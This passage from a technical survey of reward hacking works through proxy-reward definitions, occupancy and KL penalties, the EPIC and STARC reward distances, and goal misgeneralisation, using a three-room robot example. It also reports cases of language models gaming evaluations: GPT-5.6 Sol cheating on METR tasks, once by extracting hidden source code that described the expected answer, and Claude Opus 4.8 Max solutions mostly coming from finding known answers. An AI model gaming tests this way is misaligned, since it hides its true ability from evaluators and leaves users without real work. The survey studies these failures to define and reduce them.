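The proxy itself is hackable if one of its optimal policies does this.

Suppose the robot's reference policy spends 50 percent of its time in the kitchen, 45 percent in the hall and 5 percent in the shower. (The rooms are not Laidlaw and colleagues' example.) Its true reward averages $0.5\times0.8+0.45\times0.2=0.49$ per step and its observed reward 0.54. The standard deviations are about 0.313 and 0.310, and the covariance is 0.0734, so

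$$\rho=\frac{0.0734}{0.313\times0.310}\approx0.76$$

By this standard the stuck sensor is a good proxy. A robot that optimises it still goes to the shower and earns 0, which is less than 0.49, so the proxy is hackable.

The optimised robot ends up in the shower even when the correlation is 1, as it is if the reference policy is the coin toss between the kitchen and the hall. Laidlaw and colleagues consider it an advantage that their definition allows this, since realistic proxies can be very inaccurate for behaviour nobody has seen.

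Whether the result counts as hacking also depends on how good the reference policy is. Suppose the sensor is stuck at 1 in the hall instead, and the reference policy spends 80 percent of its time in the shower and 10 percent in each of the other rooms. The correlation is again about 0.76. The optimised robot goes to the hall and earns 0.2, twice as much as the reference policy, so this isn't hacking, even though the robot would have earned 0.8 in the kitchen. This threshold is natural for someone who already has a decent system and wants to know whether training on the proxy would make it worse, but it is less useful to someone who starts with a poor system.

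### Penalising new visits

The definition suggests a remedy, which is to let the agent optimise the proxy while charging it for leaving the reference policy's territory. Write $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ for the share of its discounted time that policy $\pi$ spends on each state-action pair. The departure from the reference policy is the chi-squared divergence

$$\chi^2=\sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}-1$$

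Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if $\pi$ visits nothing that the reference policy never visits, then, with returns per step and standard deviations $\sigma$ under the reference policy,

$$\frac{J_{\dot R}(\pi)-J_{\dot R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\dot R}}\;\ge\;\frac1\rho\left(\frac{J_{\hat R}(\pi)-J_{\hat R}(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma_{\hat R}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Since nobody can maximise the left side directly, they maximise the right, which is the same as maximising $J_{\hat R}(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_{\hat R}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. For the robot, $\lambda$ is about 0.20:

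| Policy | Observed reward | $\chi^2$ | Score after the penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.54 | 0 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Always shower | 1 | 19 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Always kitchen | 0.80 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 87% kitchen, 13% shower | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The last row is the best policy under the penalty. It still wastes some time in the shower, but it clearly beats the reference policy, and the theorem guarantees it a true reward of at least 0.62. However, to set $\lambda$ this way, a designer needs to know how the proxy correlates with the true reward, which nobody can observe in full. The designer would have to estimate the correlation, for instance from people's careful judgements of the reference policy's behaviour, or try several values of $\lambda$.

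Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains language models on a reward learned from people's preferences, usually penalises changes in action probabilities instead. It measures these changes with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities. But small changes in action probabilities can add up to large changes in where the agent spends its time. Suppose the robot starts in the kitchen, can't leave the shower once it is in, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If it enters the shower with probability 0.001 per step, it spends about 9 percent of its discounted time there. With a probability of 0.01 it spends about 50 percent there, although no action probability has changed by more than one percentage point. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for almost any penalty on action probabilities, no lower bound on the improvement in true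 reward is possible in general.

The choice of chi-squared over KL also matters, because a very high proxy reward in a place the reference policy rarely visits can more easily outweigh a KL penalty. When the robot goes from spending 5 percent of its time in the shower to all of it, the KL divergence of its new visits from its old ones is only $\ln 20\approx3$, while $\chi^2$ is 19.

### Results in five environments

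Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in five simulated settings. In the traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed, and the optimised cars blocked the on-ramps to keep motorway traffic flowing freely. The pandemic proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, and the glucose proxy prioritised saving money on insulin. In the tomato gridworld, the robot could stand in a sprinkler from which all the plants looked watered. For the chatbot, a large reward model stood in for the true reward, and a smaller one was the proxy.

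The table gives the median true reward over five training runs. Higher is better, so −1.15 beats −2.28.

| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on visits | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
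| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | no result |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone gave a lower true reward than the reference policy in all five cases, so all five count as hacking under the definition. The penalty on visits helped most with glucose, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the reference policy but takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic case, the penalty recovered only a small part of the possible improvement. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, actions and visits are the same, so that row compares only KL with chi-squared, and the difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

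These figures somewhat overstate how well every penalty works, because each comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward. A designer who can't see the true reward couldn't choose the strength that way. But penalties on visits also performed well over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions, which matters more in practice.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) keeps the definition but looks for the policy with the highest worst-case true return across all reward functions that have the given correlation, mean and spread under the reference policy. In the three-room example, only two functions fit. One is the real reward, and the other is worth about 0.58 in the kitchen, 0.26 in the hall and 1.68 in the shower. Under the policy with the best worst case, the robot spends 88 percent of its time in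 the kitchen and 12 percent in the shower, and earns 0.71 with either function. A designer who knew that no reward exceeds 1 could rule out the second function and keep the robot out of the shower. In tests on five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than with the penalty of Laidlaw and colleagues.

### Other definitions from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers briefly define the problem while proposing a method to reduce it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a proxy misspecified if its optimal policy earns less true reward than the best policy possible. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines hacking as a proxy reward far above the true reward at any single state-action pair. The table applies these two definitions and the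 two earlier ones to four faulty sensors. The reference policy again divides its time 50, 45 and 5 percent.

| Readings in kitchen, hall and shower | Hackable on all policies | Hackable as a correlated proxy | Misspecified | Far too high somewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.2, 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1.8, 1.2, 1 | No | No | No | Yes |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | Yes | No | No | Depends on "far" |
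| 0.1, 0.2, 0 | Yes | Not a proxy (correlation −0.58) | Yes | No |

The test of single pairs does worst because it flags the second sensor, which adds 1 everywhere without changing the robot's behaviour, and misses the fourth, which reads too low in the kitchen and so sends the robot to the hall. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* also measures the average absolute gap between the two rewards over the agent's visits, which is close to expected misalignment and has the same problem with added constants.

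Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' definition of misspecification gives the most sensible answers in this table, but it doesn't measure degree. A proxy whose best policy falls slightly short counts as just as misspecified as the stuck sensor. The definition also doesn't cover an agent that stops before it reaches the optimum. In their repair method, people compare runs of the optimised policy with runs of a reference policy, and the method then mostly lowers the reward where it was too high. This works well for the stuck shower but badly for the fourth sensor, which is why the method gradually relaxes its bias towards lowering the reward.

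*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines hacking as a process during training in which optimisation shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and degrades the true reward. By this definition, a robot that starts in the kitchen and learns to go to the shower is hacking, but one that starts in the shower and stays there isn't.

An agent can meet any of these definitions without leaving anyone worse off than if it had never been built. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) therefore compares the agent's performance with "baseline value", the value the designers would get with no agent at all. If nobody works in the kitchen without the robot, baseline value there is 0, and a robot in the shower has hacked its reward without doing any harm. To distinguish a broken vase from a catastrophe, the paper adds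 "orthogonal value", the expected value of a very simple random course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences. It is usually far below baseline value, because people have spent a long time arranging the world to suit themselves. The closer an agent brings things to orthogonal value, the more catastrophic its performance. This measure suits arguments about disaster, but orthogonal value would be very hard to calculate in a model of the real world.

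### A reward for goblins

Applying any of these definitions to a language model requires specifying the true reward, which developers rarely write down. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case where the proxy is fairly clear but the true reward isn't. OpenAI used a reward for a playful, nerdy style to train a "Nerdy" personality that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets in its audit, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem that contained neither word.

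Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The Nerdy personality later accounted for only 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of uses of the word. The habit also spread to conversations where this reward never applied. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, and later models learned from example answers that already mentioned goblins. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt of its coding tool.

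Adding a goblin tends to raise the proxy, which meets the first half of Skalse and colleagues' condition. The second half requires the true return to fall. OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming, and if the designers are indifferent to it, the true return is unchanged and no reward hacking has occurred. If they dislike repetition, reward hacking begins once the goblins become too frequent.

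They might also welcome goblins from the Nerdy personality and dislike them everywhere else. This still counts as hacking, because a policy covers all prompts. The model gains proxy reward in Nerdy conversations and loses true reward in the others, even if no single answer does both.

Under the stricter correlated-proxy definition, the goblins would count as reward hacking only if the model were worse overall than a reference model, such as the same model before its personality training. OpenAI doesn't report this comparison, and a few extra goblins would have to do a lot of harm to outweigh what the training improved. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, nevertheless includes the goblins as an example. Its informal definition, an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly, requires only that the designers dislike the result.

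### Three time horizons for one model

GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, raises a harder question because the answer changes its measured 50 percent time horizon, which METR (2026) tried to estimate. This horizon is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as improving the score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

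| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement, and 270 hours is well beyond the range where it trusts its tasks. The automatic score is the proxy, and the rows reflect different opinions about the true reward. Counting cheating as success makes the true reward equal to the proxy, so no hacking is possible. Excluding the cheating attempts avoids taking a position on the true reward but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

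METR's standard method scores a task 1 if it is solved within the rules and 0 otherwise. With these scores as the true reward, only some of Sol's cheating counts as hacking under the definition of Skalse and colleagues. If Sol cheats on a task it could have solved honestly, the true return falls from 1 to 0, and the definition applies. If Sol could not have solved the task, the true return is 0 with or without cheating, so the proxy return rises but the true return does not fall. Counting this as hacking too requires a true reward that ranks a faked success below an honest failure. This extra assumption is reasonable, since an honest failure gives the tester correct information.

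The correlated-proxy definition can't be applied to METR's test, because it compares a policy optimised for a known proxy with a reference policy, and the test provides neither. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats reward hacking as a property of the evaluator instead of the agent. On this view, hidden source code that a model can extract is a defect of the test. That is correct, but METR believes that cheating rates also depend on the model's tendencies and the exact wording of its instructions, so the same defective test can produce very different amounts of cheating.

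*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* proposes treating the user's prompt as the proxy and the user's full intention, including everything left unsaid, as the true reward. This helps with deployed systems, where users give instructions and no training reward is visible, but it still requires knowing what the user wanted. Rogero reports that the company Cursor had an automated auditor review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a benchmark of software problems, and that the auditor judged 63 percent of the successful solutions to have come from finding a known answer. That is hacking if the user wanted to measure the model's ability, but a user who only wanted the bug fixed may have lost nothing.

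## How much a small error in the reward can cost

A designer who knows that a proxy is close to the true reward would like a guarantee that optimising it will sacrifice little true reward, even if the proxy is hackable. Whether such a guarantee exists depends on how "close" is defined.

### Why plain numerical distance misleads

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that the Euclidean distance between two reward functions, treated as lists of numbers, doesn't show how differently they rank policies. Two rewards can be far apart and rank all policies in the same order, or be very close and rank them in opposite orders. Multiplying every reward by a thousand moves the list a long way without changing the ranking. If the three rooms are worth 0.008, 0.002 and 0, reversing the signs moves the list by less than 0.02 and makes the best room the worst.

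Potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from $s$ to $s'$, can also change the rewards greatly without changing the optimal policy. If the kitchen has a potential of 100 and the other rooms have 0, with $\gamma=0.9$, then entering the kitchen adds 90 to the reward and every later step there subtracts 10. The robot's reward for working there falls from 0.8 to −9.2 per step. The later penalties, discounted to the moment of entry, total −90 and exactly cancel the bonus, so the kitchen is still the best room.

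### EPIC

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove shaping and scale before they compare anything. Their distance is called EPIC, for equivalent-policy invariant comparison. The first step replaces each reward with a canonical form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb E\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are independent random states and actions from distributions that the designers choose. If shaping raises the potential of $s$ by 1, the first term falls by 1 and the term $-R(s,A,S')$ rises by 1. The potential of $s'$ cancels in the same way, and the last term removes constants. The second step takes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonical rewards over a "coverage distribution" of transitions and converts it to a distance:

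$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Equivalent rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated ones about 0.71 and opposite ones 1.

EPIC compares reward functions without considering how the environment works, which Gleave and colleagues count as an advantage. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the agent learns a reward that ranks A first, C second and B last. While A is reachable, the agent goes there as the user wants, so tests of its behaviour don't reveal the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the worst state for the user. EPIC can detect the error in advance because it compares the rewards directly.

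The regret bound also covers environments nobody has tested. If $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are optimal for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, then

$$J_{R_A}(\pi_A)-J_{R_A}(\pi_B)\;\le\;\frac{16K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

$K$ is large if the optimal policies often make transitions that are rare in the coverage distribution. The loss goes to zero as the distance does, but the constant can be very large. In the three rooms with uniform coverage, $K$ is 27, and a distance of 0.055 gives a bound above 100, although no policy can lose more than 8. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) also points out that computing the canonical form requires evaluating a learned reward on transitions outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

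### STARC, and bounds in both directions

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound measures the loss relative to the size of the rewards rather than to how much the agent could have earned. Suppose the sensor swaps its readings for the hall and the shower, so that it reports 0.8 for the kitchen, 0 for the hall and 0.2 for the shower, and someone locks the kitchen. The EPIC distance over all three rooms is only 0.24, but the robot goes to the shower and earns none of the 0.2 still available in the hall.

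Their alternative, STARC (standardised reward comparison), is defined for a given environment and has three steps:

1. Apply a linear function $c$ that gives two rewards the same result exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and by redistribution over next states. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, paying 1 in both or 2 in one and 0 in the other is the same on average.
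2. Divide the result by its size, using some norm $n$.
3. Measure the distance $d$ between the two standardised rewards.

One choice for the first step is

$$c(R)(s,a,s')=\mathbb E\big[R(s,a,S')-V^\pi(s)+\gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $S'$ follows the real transitions and $V^\pi(s)$ is the value, under $R$, of starting in $s$ and following some fixed policy $\pi$.

The distance is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that there is a constant $U$ such that, whenever $R_2$ doesn't rank $\pi_2$ below $\pi_1$,

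$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\;U\,\big(\max_\pi J_1-\min_\pi J_1\big)\,d(R_1,R_2)$$

They also prove that for some such pair of policies the loss is at least $L\,(\max_\pi J_1-\min_\pi J_1)\,d(R_1,R_2)$, with $L>0$. So the worst-case loss is small if and only if the distance is small. Gleave and colleagues had observed that no distance can bound regret from below in every environment, because in some environments the agent's actions make no difference. STARC gets its lower bound by fixing the environment.

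The table applies the measures to five faulty sensors, for a robot that can move between any two rooms at each step. The true rewards are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. EPIC with uniform coverage and half the Euclidean STARC distance are equal here. The last column gives the largest share of the available 0.8 that the robot can lose by changing its policy without lowering its expected reading. (The numbers don't come from either paper.)

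| Readings in kitchen, hall and shower | Plain distance | EPIC and STARC | Loss from maximising the readings | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8, 1.2, 1 | 1.73 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0% | 11% |
| 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0% | 44% |
| 0.8, 0.2, 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 100% | 100% |
| −0.008, −0.002, 0 | 0.83 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

The plain distance is greatest for the one harmless sensor. But in all the other rows, the largest possible loss is between one and two times the STARC distance. Those factors are specific to this environment, and $U$ may be much larger in another.

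Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random MDPs. The distance between rewards had a correlation with regret of 0.856 when measured by a STARC metric and 0.778 when measured by EPIC. Estimates in larger environments are less reliable. In a simulated robot-arm task, two rewards that differed only by shaping had an estimated distance of about 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although their true distance was 0. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly, but a regret bound calculated from such an inaccurate estimate would not be very informative.

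### Accurate on the data, bad when optimised

Outside benchmarks, developers don't have the true reward to compare with, so they usually check a learned reward on held-out data. Skalse and colleagues note that this guarantees accuracy only on the distribution the data came from. Optimisation moves the agent away from that distribution.

Suppose the data come from a robot that spends 0.1 percent of its time in the shower, and the learned reward is correct everywhere except in the shower, where it is 1 instead of 0. Its mean squared error on these data is 0.001, but a robot that optimises it stays in the shower and earns no true reward. The same can happen at any error above zero if the data include little enough time in the shower.

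Covering the rooms evenly limits the loss. If each room supplies a third of the data, a mean squared error of 0.001 means that no room's reward is off by more than about 0.055. The robot then loses at most 0.11 per step, because at worst its chosen room is overrated by about 0.055 and the best room is underrated by the same amount. Even coverage is easy with three rooms, but a language model can produce far too many different answers for any dataset to cover them evenly.

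### Leaving out part of what people value

A proxy can also omit something even if it is accurate about everything it includes. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, given certain assumptions, optimising such a proxy can lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes.

The loss from omitting a good from the proxy depends on the designers' utility function. In a hypothetical example, the robot has ten hours to divide between cleaning, $x$, and looking after the pets, $y$, and its proxy counts only cleaning. If the designers' utility is $\sqrt x+\sqrt y$, an even split is worth 4.47 and cleaning for all ten hours is worth 3.16, a loss of 29 percent. If their utility is $\ln x+\ln y$, it falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero. An unlimited loss requires both a trade-off between the two goods and an omitted good that people can't do without.

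### When further optimisation starts to hurt

A proxy often works well for a while. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* uses the polytope of occupancy measures to explain why true reward can rise and then fall while the proxy reward keeps rising. A steepest-ascent optimiser starts inside the polytope and moves in the direction of the proxy reward. True reward also rises if the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. But when the path hits a face of the polytope, it must turn to follow that face, and the new direction may lower true reward.

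The stuck shower sensor has this effect. The coordinates are the shares of time the robot spends in the three rooms, starting at a third each. Steepest ascent first moves time from the hall to the other two rooms, until the robot spends 43 percent of its time in the kitchen and 57 percent in the shower. By then, true reward has risen slightly, from 0.333 to 0.343. With no hall time left, the readings can rise further only if shower time replaces kitchen time, and true reward falls to 0.

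The paper derives a stopping rule from this picture. If the designers know that the angle is at most $\theta$, they should stop when the gain in proxy reward per unit of movement falls below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's projection onto the polytope. Here the rule stops the robot at the turn, which avoids the fall but leaves the robot far short of the 0.8 it could have earned in the kitchen. In the paper's experiments, the rule prevented every drop in true reward but lost 10 to 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule may give no protection if the designers' estimate of $\theta$ is too low.

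### Rare but enormous errors

The usual precaution in training language models is a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask when this penalty is enough. They write the proxy reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, as $x$ grows, the probability of an error above $x$ shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in $x$.

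When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can gain a lot of proxy reward with very little KL divergence from the original model by producing extreme errors slightly more often. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model makes an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. Raising the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred adds at least 10 to the average proxy reward, for a KL divergence of about 0.15. Raising the probability of an error above a million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, for a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the original probability were $e^{-t}$ instead, raising the probability of an error above 1,000 to one in a hundred would take a KL divergence of about 10. Kwa and colleagues prove that such gains are possible whenever the error is heavy-tailed, so the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence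 goes to zero. If true utility is light-tailed, it then ends up no better than the original model's.

The paper's positive result needs stronger assumptions. If error and utility are both light-tailed and independent, and utility has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes true utility grow without bound. This can fail without independence. Suppose utility is normally distributed and only mediocre answers have any error, which averages zero. The highest proxy scores then come from mediocre answers with large positive errors, and selecting for them does not increase true utility.

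Existing reward models don't seem to have the heavy tails that Kwa and colleagues' theorem requires. They scored random and model-written text with two open models and found distributions consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. Producing the best example 1 percent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of over 13. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why small reward models get over-optimised in practice, and they suspect that dependence between error and utility does. The theorem also can't apply to a reward that is always 0 or 1, such as a verifier's output. But bounding a reward can cause problems where extremes matter. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards is penalised no more for a huge loss than for any other loss past the clipping limit.

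### Treating means as ends

People who judge an agent's behaviour often give credit for progress as well as for results. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly this can go. Let $r_*$ be the best average reward per step, and let $V_*(s)$ be the long-run value of state $s$, the expected total of $r-r_*$ from there on under the optimal policy. A proxy $\hat r$ conflates reward and value to degree $\beta$ if, for some $c>0$ and constant $k$,

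$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*,\qquad 0<\beta\le1$$

The environment has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". From the common state, moving reaches the instrumental goal with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise fails. From the instrumental goal, moving leads to the terminal goal, and from there the agent always returns to the common state. The rewards are 0, −1 and $M$.

When $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $M=10$, an agent that always moves spends an average of ten steps in the common state for every step in each of the other two, so its average reward is $(10-1)/12=0.75$, the best possible. The table gives value relative to the common state.

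| State | True reward | Long-run value | Blend with $\beta=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Terminal goal | 10 | 9.25 | 9.8 |

If the learned reward is the value column, an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 7.5 per step, while one that always moves averages 1.4. The agent therefore stays forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The blend has the same effect, because staying earns 1.1 and moving earns 0.9.

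Marklund and colleagues say that even "slight" conflation causes this. With these numbers, $\beta$ must exceed about 0.22, and below that the agent behaves perfectly. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $M=1000$, a $\beta$ of about 0.011 is enough. How slight the error is also depends on the measure. The EPIC distance between the true reward and the 25 percent blend is about 0.09 with uniform coverage. A STARC distance between them, with a discount factor close to 1, is about 0.77, which is larger than the distance between unrelated rewards. STARC accounts for the fact that the agent can stay at the instrumental goal but can only rarely visit the terminal one.

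The learned reward in the example comes from a mistaken assumption about feedback. People compare pairs of one-step moves from the same state and choose according to each move's reward plus the value of the state it leads to, but the learning algorithm assumes that they consider only reward. It therefore attributes every difference in value to reward, and with unlimited comparisons that link all the states, it learns $V_*$ plus a constant.

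The problem disappears if people judge only what happens in the clip, because the algorithm's assumption is then correct. People might instead judge how good an action is compared with the best one available. The learned reward is then the "advantage", which is the true reward with potential shaping by $V_*$, minus a constant. Staying at the instrumental goal has an advantage of −1.75 and moving on has 0, so the agent moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite work showing that using the advantage as the reward preserves optimal policies, but that agents do poorly when the learned advantage is only approximate. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) describes another option, fitting reward and value to people's choices as separate functions. Marklund and colleagues doubt that the separation can be perfect.

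There is some evidence that the problem is real. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. But Marklund and colleagues concede that their definition is probably too strict to hold exactly in real settings, and their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state environment.

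### How often small errors matter

A worst case shows that a guarantee is missing but gives little information about what usually happens. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments, and most of these proxies led to reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues later found reward hacking in all five of their settings. Both groups chose proxies to study failure, so these rates are probably higher than a careful designer would see.

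*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* samples its cases instead. The experiments used grids, trees and random MDPs. Each environment had a random true reward and a second random reward, and ten mixtures of the two served as proxies, ranging from close to the true reward to unrelated to it. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. That figure includes even tiny drops, and drops were less likely when the proxy was close to the true reward. It is the best estimate here of how common the effect is among arbitrary errors, but designers' errors aren't arbitrary, and few real tasks resemble a random MDP.

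For language models, the paper cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, who trained models on a learned copy of a "gold standard" reward. True performance rose and then fell, but it fell less steeply when the reward model was larger or had more training data. Better reward models help, but the models trained on them keep improving too, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that recent models still exploit flawed scores.

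## Misaligned goals learned from a correct reward

The robot with the three rooms can end up in the wrong room even when its sensor works perfectly. Suppose its makers train it in houses where the left door leads to the kitchen and the right door to the hall, and the sensor correctly reads 0.8 in the kitchen and 0.2 in the hall. The robot learns to go left. Then it starts work in a house where the two rooms are swapped. It still steers around the furniture, but it goes left and stays in the hall. It gets 0.6 less reward per step than it would in the kitchen, and because its training is over, the low readings don't change its behaviour.

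The training rewards were consistent with two goals, going to the kitchen and going left, and the robot learned the wrong one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. A CRMDP can represent it only with a corruption function that leaves every reward unchanged, $C_s(r)=r$, so the loss doesn't come from the reward.

### Telling a wrong goal from lost competence

A robot that bumped into a wall until its battery ran out would also earn little in the new house. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two failures by comparing two explanations of a policy's behaviour. One treats the policy as an "agent" that acts to earn some reward function $R$. The other treats it as a "device" $d$, a rule that turns observations into actions without any aim. Each explanation gives a probability for a trajectory $\tau$, the record of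 one run:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms are prior probabilities. A policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average over its runs there.

Langosco and colleagues checked the formula on a grid. The agent explanation had a probability of 0.9999 for routes to the goal's former location and 0.07 for routes that wandered at random after the starting point changed. They had written these routes to imitate the two failures, so the check covers only clear cases. They also concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

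The formula omits one condition of Langosco and colleagues' verbal definition, which is that the agent must appear to optimise a different reward. A robot that heads for the kitchen and finds the door locked earns little reward while plainly pursuing a goal, so it counts as goal misgeneralisation under the formula but not under the verbal definition.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, close the gap with a condition on capability. In their definition, a model is capable of a task in some setting if a little tuning is enough for it to do the task well there. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if, without any tuning, one can view the behaviour as achieving that goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when three things hold in the test setting:

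- The model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires.
- Its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal.
- Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

The definition excludes the case of a robot stopped by a locked door, because no amount of tuning would get the robot through. It applies to any learning system and does not require the model to represent a goal internally.

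One example from Shah and colleagues is an agent that earns reward for visiting coloured spheres in the right order. During training, an expert bot showed it the order. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent kept following the bot and collecting penalties, although it could observe the penalties. When they instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. The stuck agent lost little reward, but the agent that followed the wrong bot scored far worse than one acting at random.

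The remedies differ too. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of its environment and a biased model of the reward. A better model of the environment makes such an agent more competent, but may also help it get further towards the wrong goal.

It can be hard to check that the reward was correct. InstructGPT, an early language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Shah and colleagues list this only as a possible example of a misaligned goal learned from a correct reward, because the model's raters were told to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred such answers, in which case the reward was misspecified.

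### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to reach a single coin, the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end. When they then put the coin in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

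An agent that ignores the coin still hits it by accident quite often, so the success rate means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their trained agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels, and a program that moved right with random jumps got it in 55.50 percent. They attribute the difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (They scored the runs differently from Langosco and colleagues, so the two sets of results aren't comparable.)

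The researchers' own agent first explored 50 test levels without any reward and formed two hypotheses about what the reward was for. A person resolved the ambiguity by picking the right one. The agent then trained on that hypothesis and got the coin in 71.70 percent of levels. The result is hard to check because the method is proprietary to a company where some of the researchers work.

More varied training also helps. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at pursuing it.

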